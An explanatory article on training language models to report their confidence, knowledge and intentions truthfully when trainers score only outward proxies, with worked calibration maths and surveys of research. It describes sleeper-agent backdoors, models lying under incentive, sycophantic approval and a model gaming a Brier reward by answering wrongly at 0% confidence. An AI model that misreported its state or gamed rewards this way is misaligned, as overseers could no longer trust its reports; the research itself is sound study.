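# Training Language Models to Report Their Internal States When Trainers See Only Outward Signs

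## What is a self-report, and what can a trainer see of the state behind it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants built on these networks sometimes make statements about themselves. An assistant may write that it is fairly sure of an answer, that it does not know a figure, or that it changed a line of code to fix a bug. People act on such statements, so developers want to train models to make them truthfully. To do this, trainers have to score the statements, but "fairly sure" describes a state inside the network that they usually cannot see.

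Suppose a user asks a model when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the model answers 1494 and adds that it is 90% sure. The trainer's answer key lists 1494 but has no entry for the 90%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this set-up. Given a question x, the model outputs written reasoning r, an answer a, and a stated confidence c between 0 and 1. An automatic checker then returns z = V(x, a), which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer can compare c with z afterwards, but z measures only whether the answer was right, and the trainer wanted to learn about the model itself.

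The 90% is a self-report, a model's statement about its own state, such as how sure it is, what it knows or what it was trying to do. An internal state is a property of the model's computation that affects what it does, whether or not it shows in the text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, prefer "internal state" to "mental state" because people link mental states with consciousness, and one can ask whether a report is true without settling whether the model is conscious. A proxy is an observable sign that the trainer scores in place of the internal state. Here the proxy is whether "1494" is correct.

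The state behind the 90% is hard to identify because it could be any of several things. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares the probability a model assigns to its chosen option, how often it repeats an answer over many samples, and the confidence it states in words or numbers. On multiple-choice questions, the model's own probabilities matched its success rate best and the written numbers worst. So "the model's uncertainty" may refer to more than one state, and a report could track one but miss another.

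| Self-report about | What the internal state might be | What the trainer can observe | A case where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The probability the network assigns to its answer | Whether the answer was right | A blind guess among four options turns out right |
| Knowledge | A fact the network relies on across related questions | The answer the model gives, or a judge's rating of it | Under pressure, the model contradicts the answer it gives to a neutral question |
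| Intentions | A plan or a conditional rule in the computation | What the model did next | A model behaves well until a trigger appears in its input |

The knowledge case comes from *The MASK Benchmark*, in which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models neutral questions about checkable facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then gave each model a prompt with an incentive to state something else. No model in their main comparison, which covered models from early 2025 or before, was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The "belief" is itself a proxy, because it is only how the model answers without pressure to answer otherwise.

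*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes "sleeper agents", models that, for example, behave normally when the prompt contains the year 2023 but switch to a hidden dangerous policy when it contains 2024. A trainer who tests only on 2023 prompts sees only normal behavior, and would give the highest score to the model's report of its intentions, "I mean no harm".

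### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and grounding

A self-report is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model represents. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty and answers 1498 however anyone phrases the question. If it then writes "I know when they signed it", the report is honest because it fits everything the model represents about the treaty, but it is inaccurate because the model does not know the date. A trainer with an answer key would mark the report down even though the model did not lie.

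Sincerity can also be very hard to establish. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, said it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens, as taught in school. Researchers who traced the computation found two parallel routes instead, one estimating the rough size of the sum and one looking up its last digit. The model's account was false, but the tracing did not establish whether the model represented it as true anywhere.

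A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the rate at which its answers are right. Of all the answers to which it attaches 90% confidence, nine in ten should be correct. Calibration therefore has to be measured over many answers, and a single question about a treaty cannot show it. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the tendency of right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right.

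| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on the six right answers, 80% on the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| C | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, with answers grouped by stated confidence and each group weighted by its size. For model B this is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case, here a right answer, above a random negative one, with a tie counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Model C's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2,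 and the two tie in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Wang and colleagues make the same point about constant confidence. Model B perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, yet every answer it gives at 80% confidence is wrong. Real models tend to state high confidence. When Wang and colleagues sampled three open models on a set of mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also clustered at high values.

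Although Model C looks like what a trainer would want, its numbers might come from a rule such as "80% for history, 40% for chemistry", which anyone with a record of its past scores could write down. Under that rule, the model would still report 80% even if its internal state were split between 1494 and 1529. The rule lacks grounding, the property that changing the internal state would change the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a simple example of an accurate but ungrounded report. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the network design behind most current chat models) because it learned that sentence in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

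More transcripts do not help much here. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, a model's explanation of its answer is a further computation, which starts from the answer already given and need not involve whatever drove the decision. Suppose an experimenter changes some internal feature, the answer changes, and the explanation never mentions the feature. The computation that produced the explanation may have ignored the feature or used it without naming it, and the text looks the same either way.

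### When a report counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and does so through a causal process that connects the state to the report. In the first of two cases they use to test this definition, they asked Google's Gemini model for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They judge that the whole account is most likely an imitation of how human writers talk.

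The second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The researchers had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded "low". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents and concluded "high". The judgement was not always right, but when it was, the temperature had influenced the verdict through the sentence, which is enough to meet their definition.

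That may not be enough, because anyone could read the sentence about quivering scents and reach the same verdict. Lindsey reports this objection from other researchers and finds it persuasive. The temperature report lacks privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data does not have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have such access as mixed.

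Lindsey's own definition sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: it depends causally on the thing it describes, so that a different state would produce a different description.
3. Internality: the causal path runs inside the network and does not pass through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its own state internally, before or while it writes the report, and the report derives from that.

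The temperature report meets the second criterion and fails the third. A thought experiment motivates the fourth. Suppose someone stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" in response to the question, then add "love" because the stimulation makes that word more likely. The sentence is true and the state caused it, but the network need not have recognised the state before the word appeared. Lindsey concedes that the paper's experiments, which plant a concept in the network and ask what the model notices, give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has since adopted the same four criteria.

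How much of this a trainer needs depends on the report. If a model judges its confidence in the answer 1494 by rereading its own hesitant reasoning, the number it gives fails internality but may still be useful. Internality matters more for reports of intentions, because a report that only restates what the transcript reveals adds little for an overseer who can read the transcript. The worrying cases are those where the transcript looks fine.

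### How trainers change a model, and how researchers look inside

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example responses and adjusts the network's weights to make those responses more probable. To teach a model to report its confidence this way, the trainer must write a number into the example and decide whether the answer "1494" should get 90% or 60% without seeing the model's internal state.

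In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. In *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, a response receives 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and −1 if it does not. Under that rule, "1494, 90% sure" and "1494, 20% sure" receive the same reward. Scoring rules fix this by making the reward also depend on the stated confidence. When there is no answer key, trainers often use a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer.

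A reward model makes mistakes, and a network that maximises its score may learn to exploit them. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that π produces. Some trainers drop the penalty. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that models learning to reason at length move far from their starting point anyway. KL compares only the probabilities of text, so if training changes which internal signal drives a reported "90%" without changing those probabilities, the penalty is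 zero.

A low-rank adapter reduces the resources needed for either kind of training. The trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products add a small correction to them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used such adapters to teach an open model with 32 billion parameters to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences. They never trained it to describe those preferences. At an early checkpoint, the preferences implied by its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its stated preferences correlated only 0.25 with those its choices implied. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Someone watching only the choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed the much larger one in the self-reports.

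Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from them. In its simplest form it computes g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are fitted to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. Barez and colleagues report that a simple probe identified triggered inputs to sleeper agents with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. They also caution that a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but doesn't show that the model uses it.

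A probe's reading also depends on when it is taken. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, fitted probes for four affective states, including wellbeing and interest, in eight models, and asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9 during conversations. The rating question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Where ratings and probe readings were correlated, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when read after the question and 2.0% when read before it. A trainer who asks "how sure are you?" may therefore be scoring a report on a state that the question helped to produce. However, the states in this study were akin to moods, and a model's uncertainty about a date might change less when the model is questioned.

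## Why can reward alone leave open what a report tracks?

Even if a trainer has settled which internal state "90% sure" should describe, the reward still depends on a proxy, and a model can earn the same reward in more than one way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation.

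Their example is an AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To forecast that false picture accurately, the predictor would have to represent the tampering in some form, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

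To get an answer, they train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. They can score it only on easy cases, where a person watching the video can tell what happened. Two different reporters get all of these cases right. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the forecast video. If a theft leaves no visible trace, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. The owners can't use this case for training because they would also think the diamond was safe.

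Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the simulator or the other reporter. They reject a training scheme as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it yields a bad reporter, so their argument shows that the scheme isn't guaranteed to produce a good one. It gives little evidence of how often the scheme would fail.

The two reporters have close counterparts in self-report, even though the diamond is outside the network and a self-report is about the network itself. A translator bases the statement "I am sure" on the network's own confidence, while a simulator says it whenever the answer looks like one given by someone who is sure. Simulation may be easy for a language model to learn, because predicting human text already requires a good model of what people believe and find convincing. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could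 reuse such a model instead of building its own.

### How errors in the proxy change the best report

Write x for everything the network can use when it produces the report. Let Z be the internal state, 1 for sure and 0 for unsure, and let P be the proxy, here a judge's opinion of whether the model should say it is sure. A reporter r outputs 1 or 0 and earns a point when it agrees with P, so its expected score per report is

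J(r) = Pr( r(x) = P )

Z does not appear in this formula. It matters only through its relation to P. Let e(x) = Pr(P ≠ Z | x) be the chance that the judge is wrong about input x. On that input the translator scores 1 − e(x), and a reporter that gives the opposite answer scores e(x). The most that any reporter can gain over the translator is therefore

max J(r) − J(translator) = E[ max(0, 2e(x) − 1) ]

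This is zero unless there are recognisable inputs on which the judge is wrong more often than right.

Suppose P agrees with Z on 900 of 1,000 reports, and all 100 disagreements arise because the judge trusts long, fluent answers. In those cases the network was unsure, but the answer read well, so the judge rewarded the report "I am sure". The simulator, which predicts the judge, scores 1,000, and the translator scores 900. Collecting more reports scored by the same judge only makes the simulator's advantage clearer.

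Now suppose the 100 disagreements are random flips, as if the judge pressed the wrong button one time in ten. The input doesn't show when a flip will come, so the best prediction of the judge's answer is Z itself, and no reporter can beat the translator's expected score of 900. A reporter that imitated the judge by adding its own random flips at the same rate would agree with P only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, for an expected score of 820.

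| Where the judge errs, over 1,000 reports | Translator's score | Best judge-predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| On all of 100 long, fluent answers | 900 | 1,000 |
| On 100 of 125 long, fluent answers | 900 | 975 |
| On 100 of 400 long, fluent answers | 900 | 900 |
| On a random tenth of all reports | 900 (expected) | 900 (expected) |
| Nowhere | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first four rows, the judge is right 90% of the time. A trainer who measured only that overall rate would not know whether the reward favoured misreporting.

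The third row holds only if the report is a plain yes or no. If the reporter must instead state the probability that the judge will say "sure", and the training loss rewards accurate probabilities, the reporter scores better by knowing that the judge errs on a quarter of long answers. Christiano and colleagues make this point about training a model to predict human answers, where any quirk in those answers gives the simulator an advantage. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative.

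Training may not find the simulator even if it scores higher. If a model never says "I am sure" while unsure, it never gets a reward that would teach it to. Networks also tend to fit simple patterns first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 experiments in which strong models learned from a weaker model's labels and became more accurate than the weaker model, apparently because the correct concept was already prominent in the stronger model. They still copied some of its errors. "Trust long answers" is a simple pattern too, so simplicity alone may not protect the translator from this judge.

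Trainers could try to remove the errors. Christiano and colleagues propose using a second AI system to point out how a judge might be mistaken, and searching for the few training examples with unusual influence on the reporter so that people could recheck or discard them. They are fairly hopeful about this. If 10,000 examples were enough to teach an honest reporter, they could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But in the first row of the table, discarding the 100 long answers only turns the simulator's lead into a tie at 900.

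### When the proxy is never wrong in training

When the translator and the simulator earn equal reward, the result depends on which the network learns more easily from its starting point. Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would favour the translator. A penalty on complexity might do so, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human judgement, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. Yet if the predictor's concepts are numerous and unlike ours, the mapping could be larger than the model of human judgement. A penalty on computing time might also help, because the translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator must reason from the video. That advantage disappears if the training cases are easy to reason about.

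The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which would reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A reporter could get this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its report would be grounded in the state but would convey nothing about what the state represents. To be useful, a report must also change in a way that matches the change in what the state represents.

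Experiments on real networks show similar ties. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied language models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. In one experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to otherwise identical training data. The models' answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages, where the models tended to judge AI-written messages as more human than human-written ones. On the chats, the answers followed a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the original model. Although every label was correct, the training linked the answers to a feature that indicates AI writing in news but human writing in chat. The models were judging texts rather than their own states, but the trainer's difficulty is the same.

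In an experiment closer to self-report, Tang, Kim and colleagues (*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, 2026) trained small open models to state how strongly one of their own neurons had responded at a given word, using the neuron's real activation as the label. On new text, the stated values correlated strongly with the real ones. They then overwrote the activation with a different number while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, at words before the end of the text, the reports matched the new number no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information that normally accompanies it, a failure the researchers call causal bypass.

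In early layers, close to the question, some reports did follow the overwritten number, with correlations as high as 0.86. The same kind of training therefore produced grounded reports for some neurons and ungrounded ones for others. This training was supervised rather than reward-based, which gave the trainers a large advantage because their label was the state itself, while someone scoring "I am sure" has only a sign of the state.

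### How a community teaches words for pain

Parents face a version of this problem when they teach a child to say "that hurts", because they cannot feel the child's pain. Skinner, a behaviourist, explained speech, like other behaviour, by the consequences that had followed it in the past. In *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, Skinner (1945) proposed that a community of speakers teaches words for private events by responding to what its members can observe.

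Extracts in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, which reprints the essay, describe two kinds of evidence that adults can use to teach a child to report pain. One is a public accompaniment of the pain, such as a sharp blow or damaged tissue. The other is a collateral response, something else the same pain makes the child do. A toothache often has no visible cause, so adults rely on the hand on the jaw, the grimace and the groan, and they are sometimes wrong. Skinner thought the teaching could still work, because the public sign and the private event need only occur together often enough for the word to be reinforced on balance. A child can also learn a word for something public and extend it to a private event that partly resembles it.

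Skinner says this list of methods is complete and uses it to explain why people have never developed a stable, uniform vocabulary for private events. People who learned "anxious" from different outward signs may be using the word for different private events.

A trainer who rewards "I am sure" based on how an answer looks is like the adult watching the child's jaw. Skinner's condition concerns how closely the sign and the state correlate, but the 1,000 reports show that the pattern of exceptions also matters. If the parents misread the child at random, "that hurts" would still track pain. But if they gave sympathy whenever the child groaned, and only then, the child would get the most sympathy by groaning, however the tooth felt.

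Children learn to report headaches even though nobody else can see them. This may be partly because pain is hard to ignore, whereas a child has to work out what adults will notice. Parents and children also have similar bodies, so the state the child attaches to the word is more likely to be the one the parents mean. Neither advantage clearly applies to a language model. It has read a vast number of human reports of doubt and pain before any trainer rewards it for one, so it can write a convincing report without having any corresponding state.

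Skinner complains in the same chapter (B. F. Skinner Foundation extracts) that, with private events, nobody can explain a verbal response by pointing to the stimulus that controls it. A trainer is much better off in this respect, because they can record the network's activations and change them. Tang and colleagues did this during training. On some examples, they replaced the neuron's activation with a random value and scored the report against that value, while scoring other reports against natural activations. A model that estimated the activation from the surrounding text would be wrong on the altered examples. Most of the causal bypass disappeared, accuracy on natural activations held up, and the benefit was larger on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text.

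This worked because the researchers knew which number the report was about. The skill carried over to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers left out of training. Nobody can yet identify the number to overwrite for a report like "I changed that line to fix a bug".

### Training on self-questions with checkable answers

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, wanted to know whether an AI system has states that might matter morally, such as pain or desire. Because no one has correct answers to check such reports against, they propose training a model on questions about itself that do have known answers, such as whether it can take images as input, how accurate it is on a given topic, and what it would reply to a particular prompt. They hope the model will learn to consult its internal states to answer these questions, and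 will still do so when asked whether it is in pain.

They propose to check for this by holding out whole categories of questions from training. A trainer might train the model on questions about uncertainty and task performance, test it on questions about which text influenced an answer, and only then ask about desires. They would also limit easier ways of getting the right answer, for example by removing training text that describes the model and by preventing the model from producing many answers and counting how often it was right.

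Some of the remaining influence would come from human writing about feelings. To estimate it, they would train a control model on matched questions that require no self-knowledge, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy?" If the model trained on questions about itself were much more likely than the control to say that it has desires, the difference would measure the effect of those questions. They also suggest tagging sentences such as "I am in pain" and "AI assistants are never conscious" as liable to distort self-reports, then always questioning the model under the opposite tag. They do not expect the tags to work perfectly, because the same weights learn from both kinds of text.

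This plan is similar to that of the vault's owners, who trained on easy questions and hoped for honest answers to hard ones. Holding out categories is an improvement, because a model that had only memorised answers in the trained categories would fail. But the trainer can grade a held-out category only if they know the correct answers, so a model that treats uncheckable questions differently from checkable ones would pass every such test. Perez and Long say they are not confident the method can make self-reports reliable enough.

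Evidence on transfer is mixed. The broader test, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), trained models on records of their own behaviour and found no broad transfer between kinds of question. Training on how often a model did something under given conditions improved its reports of those rates but not its predictions for particular items. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies. But the product-choosing model that Atkinson and colleagues trained shows at least some transfer from making choices to describing the preferences behind them. *Looking Inward* (2024), which trained models to predict their own behaviour, judged Perez and Long's proposal more plausible in light of its results, though it called the introspection it had found limited. All of these tests concern choices and behaviour that an experimenter can observe, so moving to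 questions about pain would be a larger step than any of them involved.

Training can also change the state that the report describes. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* describes a romantic chatbot whose users like it to have preferences. If training rewards the chatbot both for saying that it has preferences and for being truthful, the way to do both is to acquire some. Its claim to have preferences would then be true, but might have been false before training. Perez and Long point out that a denial can still be evidence about the original model. If training could have created the state but not removed it, a trained model's truthful denial is evidence that the original lacked the state too.

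### Telling the model how good the judge is

Harris and colleagues leave the faulty reward in place and describe its faults to the model. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training example has a label describing the kind of evaluator that will score the response. In deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training. The label for the judge who trusts long, fluent answers would state that bias. The 100 points for saying "I am sure" while unsure might then teach the model how to please that judge, without teaching it to misreport to everyone.

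The researchers ran two small experiments, neither on self-reports. The first used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and 3,240 pairs of political prompts. Another model wrote responses from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. From each position, it argued well for that position's side and weakly for the other. The researchers trained one group of models on these responses with no labels, one with the correct label for each position, and one with the labels shuffled. They then tested all the models on 1,350 new pairs, giving those trained with labels the label "unbiased", which none had seen in training.

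| Model | Even-handed on paired prompts |
|---|---|
| No label | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| Before any of this training | 82.0% |

The correct labels recovered 15.0 of the 32.2 percentage points lost to the biased data. Shuffled labels had no effect, so the extra words in the prompt did not cause the gain. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as directional.

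The second experiment is closer to the problem of a judge who can be flattered. Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, which was wrong half the time, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The model received 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for approving one, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gave s as a percentage of its maximum, from 33% to 100%. After training, the researchers set the label to 0% to represent an evaluator who cannot be flattered.

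| Model | Wrongly approved the user's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| Before any of this training | 47.4% | 52.6% |

The untrained model's two figures add up to 100%, so the approval rate appears to be a share of all answers. If so, that model approved nearly every wrong sum it saw. The averages for correct labels also combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as the original model.

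The average value of s was 1, so a model without a correct label got the same average reward for approving a wrong sum as for rejecting it. The unlabelled models finished almost exactly where the original model had started. With a correct label, honesty brought a higher reward whenever s was below 1, which was the case for about half the training examples. The model therefore had direct practice at being honest with less suggestible evaluators, and the 0% label was a further step in the same direction. A harder test would train only on labels for which flattery brought the higher reward. The three failed runs also show that training can fail to produce the behaviour with the higher reward even when the label makes it available.

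To use the method for self-reports, a trainer might label some examples "the judge reads only the answer" and others "the judge has an answer key", then question the model under the label "the judge can see your internal state". Harris and colleagues raise an objection that has some force here. A model may use the label to guess which real evaluation it faces, and so give less weight to a label that describes an evaluation nobody carries out. They are uncertain, but think it will take such labels somewhat seriously. They also accept that labels will describe the feedback imperfectly, but reply that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback.

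Christiano and colleagues' argument also suggests that, even as the judges who provide the labels become better informed, a translator and a reporter that simulates better-informed judges could give the same answers on every example that anyone can score. Under the final label, the translator would report the network's state, and the simulator what a very well-informed person would conclude about it. Their answers would differ wherever the state leaves no evidence that such a person could recognise.

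## Does rewarding calibrated confidence teach a model to report its own uncertainty?

Confidence is the easiest self-report to score, because an answer key shows whether the answer was right. The trainer still needs a rule for scoring a stated confidence such as 90% against a single right or wrong answer.

### Why the Brier score favours the true probability

A scoring rule takes a stated confidence q and an outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and returns a score. The rule is proper if the expected score is best when q equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is the squared error (q − z)², so lower is better. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is

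p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the model states, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. A model that states 90% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.09 more on average than one that states 60%.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't give a model the best expected result for reporting its actual chance of being right. If a model has probability p of being right and reports confidence q, its expected absolute error is p + q(1 − 2p). Whenever p is above one half, this error falls as q rises, so the best report is 100%. Training with this score would teach a model with a 60% chance of being right to claim certainty.

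The "true chance" depends on who is estimating it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model has written "1494", the answer is either right or wrong. So p has to mean the chance of being right given whatever the network can use when it writes its confidence. That may include an internal state of uncertainty, but also the question's subject and wording, and the reasoning the model has just written.

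The outcome also depends on how answers are checked. On one dataset, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. If the key has "1494" and the model writes "June 1494", the answer is marked wrong (z = 0). Strictly, then, the model gets the most reward on average by reporting its chance of matching the key.

### Rewarding accuracy as well as calibration

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. It adds a point for a right answer:

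R = z − (q − z)²

By the result above, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². A model that states q = p therefore receives p² on average. This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If 1494 has a 60% chance of being right and 1529 has a 30% chance, the model receives an average of 0.36 for answering "1494, 60% sure" and 0.09 for answering "1529, 30% sure".

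Without the extra point, the model has no incentive to answer well. It can get the best possible Brier score, a loss of 0, every time by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A genuine attempt with a 90% chance of success loses 0.09 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, on the Brier score alone, it got almost nothing right on any of four datasets. These included easy mathematics problems on which the same model scored 95% after training on correctness alone.

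Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe from this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Two conditions are enough to ensure that neither false confidence nor a deliberately wrong answer earns more:

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for all c between 0 and 1

f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

Under the condition on the slopes, raising c increases the reward for a right answer and reduces the reward for a wrong one, and the two effects balance at c = p. The gap between f and g therefore never shrinks as confidence rises, so it only needs to be checked at c = 0. RLCR passes because f and g are both 0 at that point. The Brier score alone fails because a right answer at zero confidence gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0.

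If a trainer doubles the weight on the Brier term, a calibrated model earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better to answer "Unknown" at 0% confidence than to attempt a question it is more likely to get wrong than right. With this reward, accuracy on questions with some of the evidence removed was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. Doubling the weight barely lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but wiped it out on another. The conditions therefore show where a model could gain by cheating, but they don't predict whether it will learn to do so in training.

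Rewards with the same best report can still teach models to report different levels of confidence. Tan and colleagues designed several rewards under which the best report was always q = p, but the penalties for overstating and understating confidence differed. Models trained with lighter penalties for overstating generally ended up more overconfident, so training must not have fully reached the best report.

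### What the score cannot distinguish

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and gets 90% of the history questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right. We can compare three ways it could state its confidence.

| How the model chooses its number | History | Chemistry | Calibration error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states its overall accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
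| Reads its own internal uncertainty | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Reads only the topic of the question | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.17 |

The constant report has an expected Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For both the topic rule and reading an internal state, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on history and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on chemistry, which averages 0.17. So the Brier score improves on calibration error, because it rewards the model for telling the two kinds of question apart. RLCR's average reward is 0.49 for the constant report and 0.53 for each of the other two, so it doesn't favor reading an internal state over the topic rule.

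A reporter gets more reward from reading the internal state than from reading the topic only if the state carries information about correctness that the topic lacks. Suppose that on half the chemistry questions the network's state strongly favors one answer and the network is right 80% of the time, while on the other half its state is split between answers and it is right 20% of the time. A reporter that reads this state has an expected loss of 0.125, while the topic reader's is still 0.17. But a reporter that estimates difficulty from the wording could do as well as the state reader if the questions with split states are also the ones that look hard.

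A proper scoring rule can also reward a model for departing from its internal state. If the network assigns 95% probability to its answers about treaties but gets only 60% of them right, reporting 95% has an expected loss of 0.36, while reporting 60% has an expected loss of 0.24. A user deciding whether to trust a treaty's date is better off with the 60%. But a trainer who wanted to learn the network's internal probability has rewarded it for reporting a different number. That number might still depend on the internal state if the model arrives at it by lowering its internal 95%.

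Other models can often predict a model's success about as well as the model itself can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Given the full response, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. Given only the question, neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own success. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, but it answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked as well.

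Their AUROC results are more informative. A Qwen3 8B model trained on the records of eight models separated Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Training it only on Llama's record gave 0.86, which means that much of what predicts one model's errors also predicts other models' errors. If the same signs of difficulty predict every model's errors, a calibration reward gives a model little incentive to use information about its own internal state.

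### What calibration training has achieved

Most of the experiments used small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with only one, and a third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally its confidence. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on.

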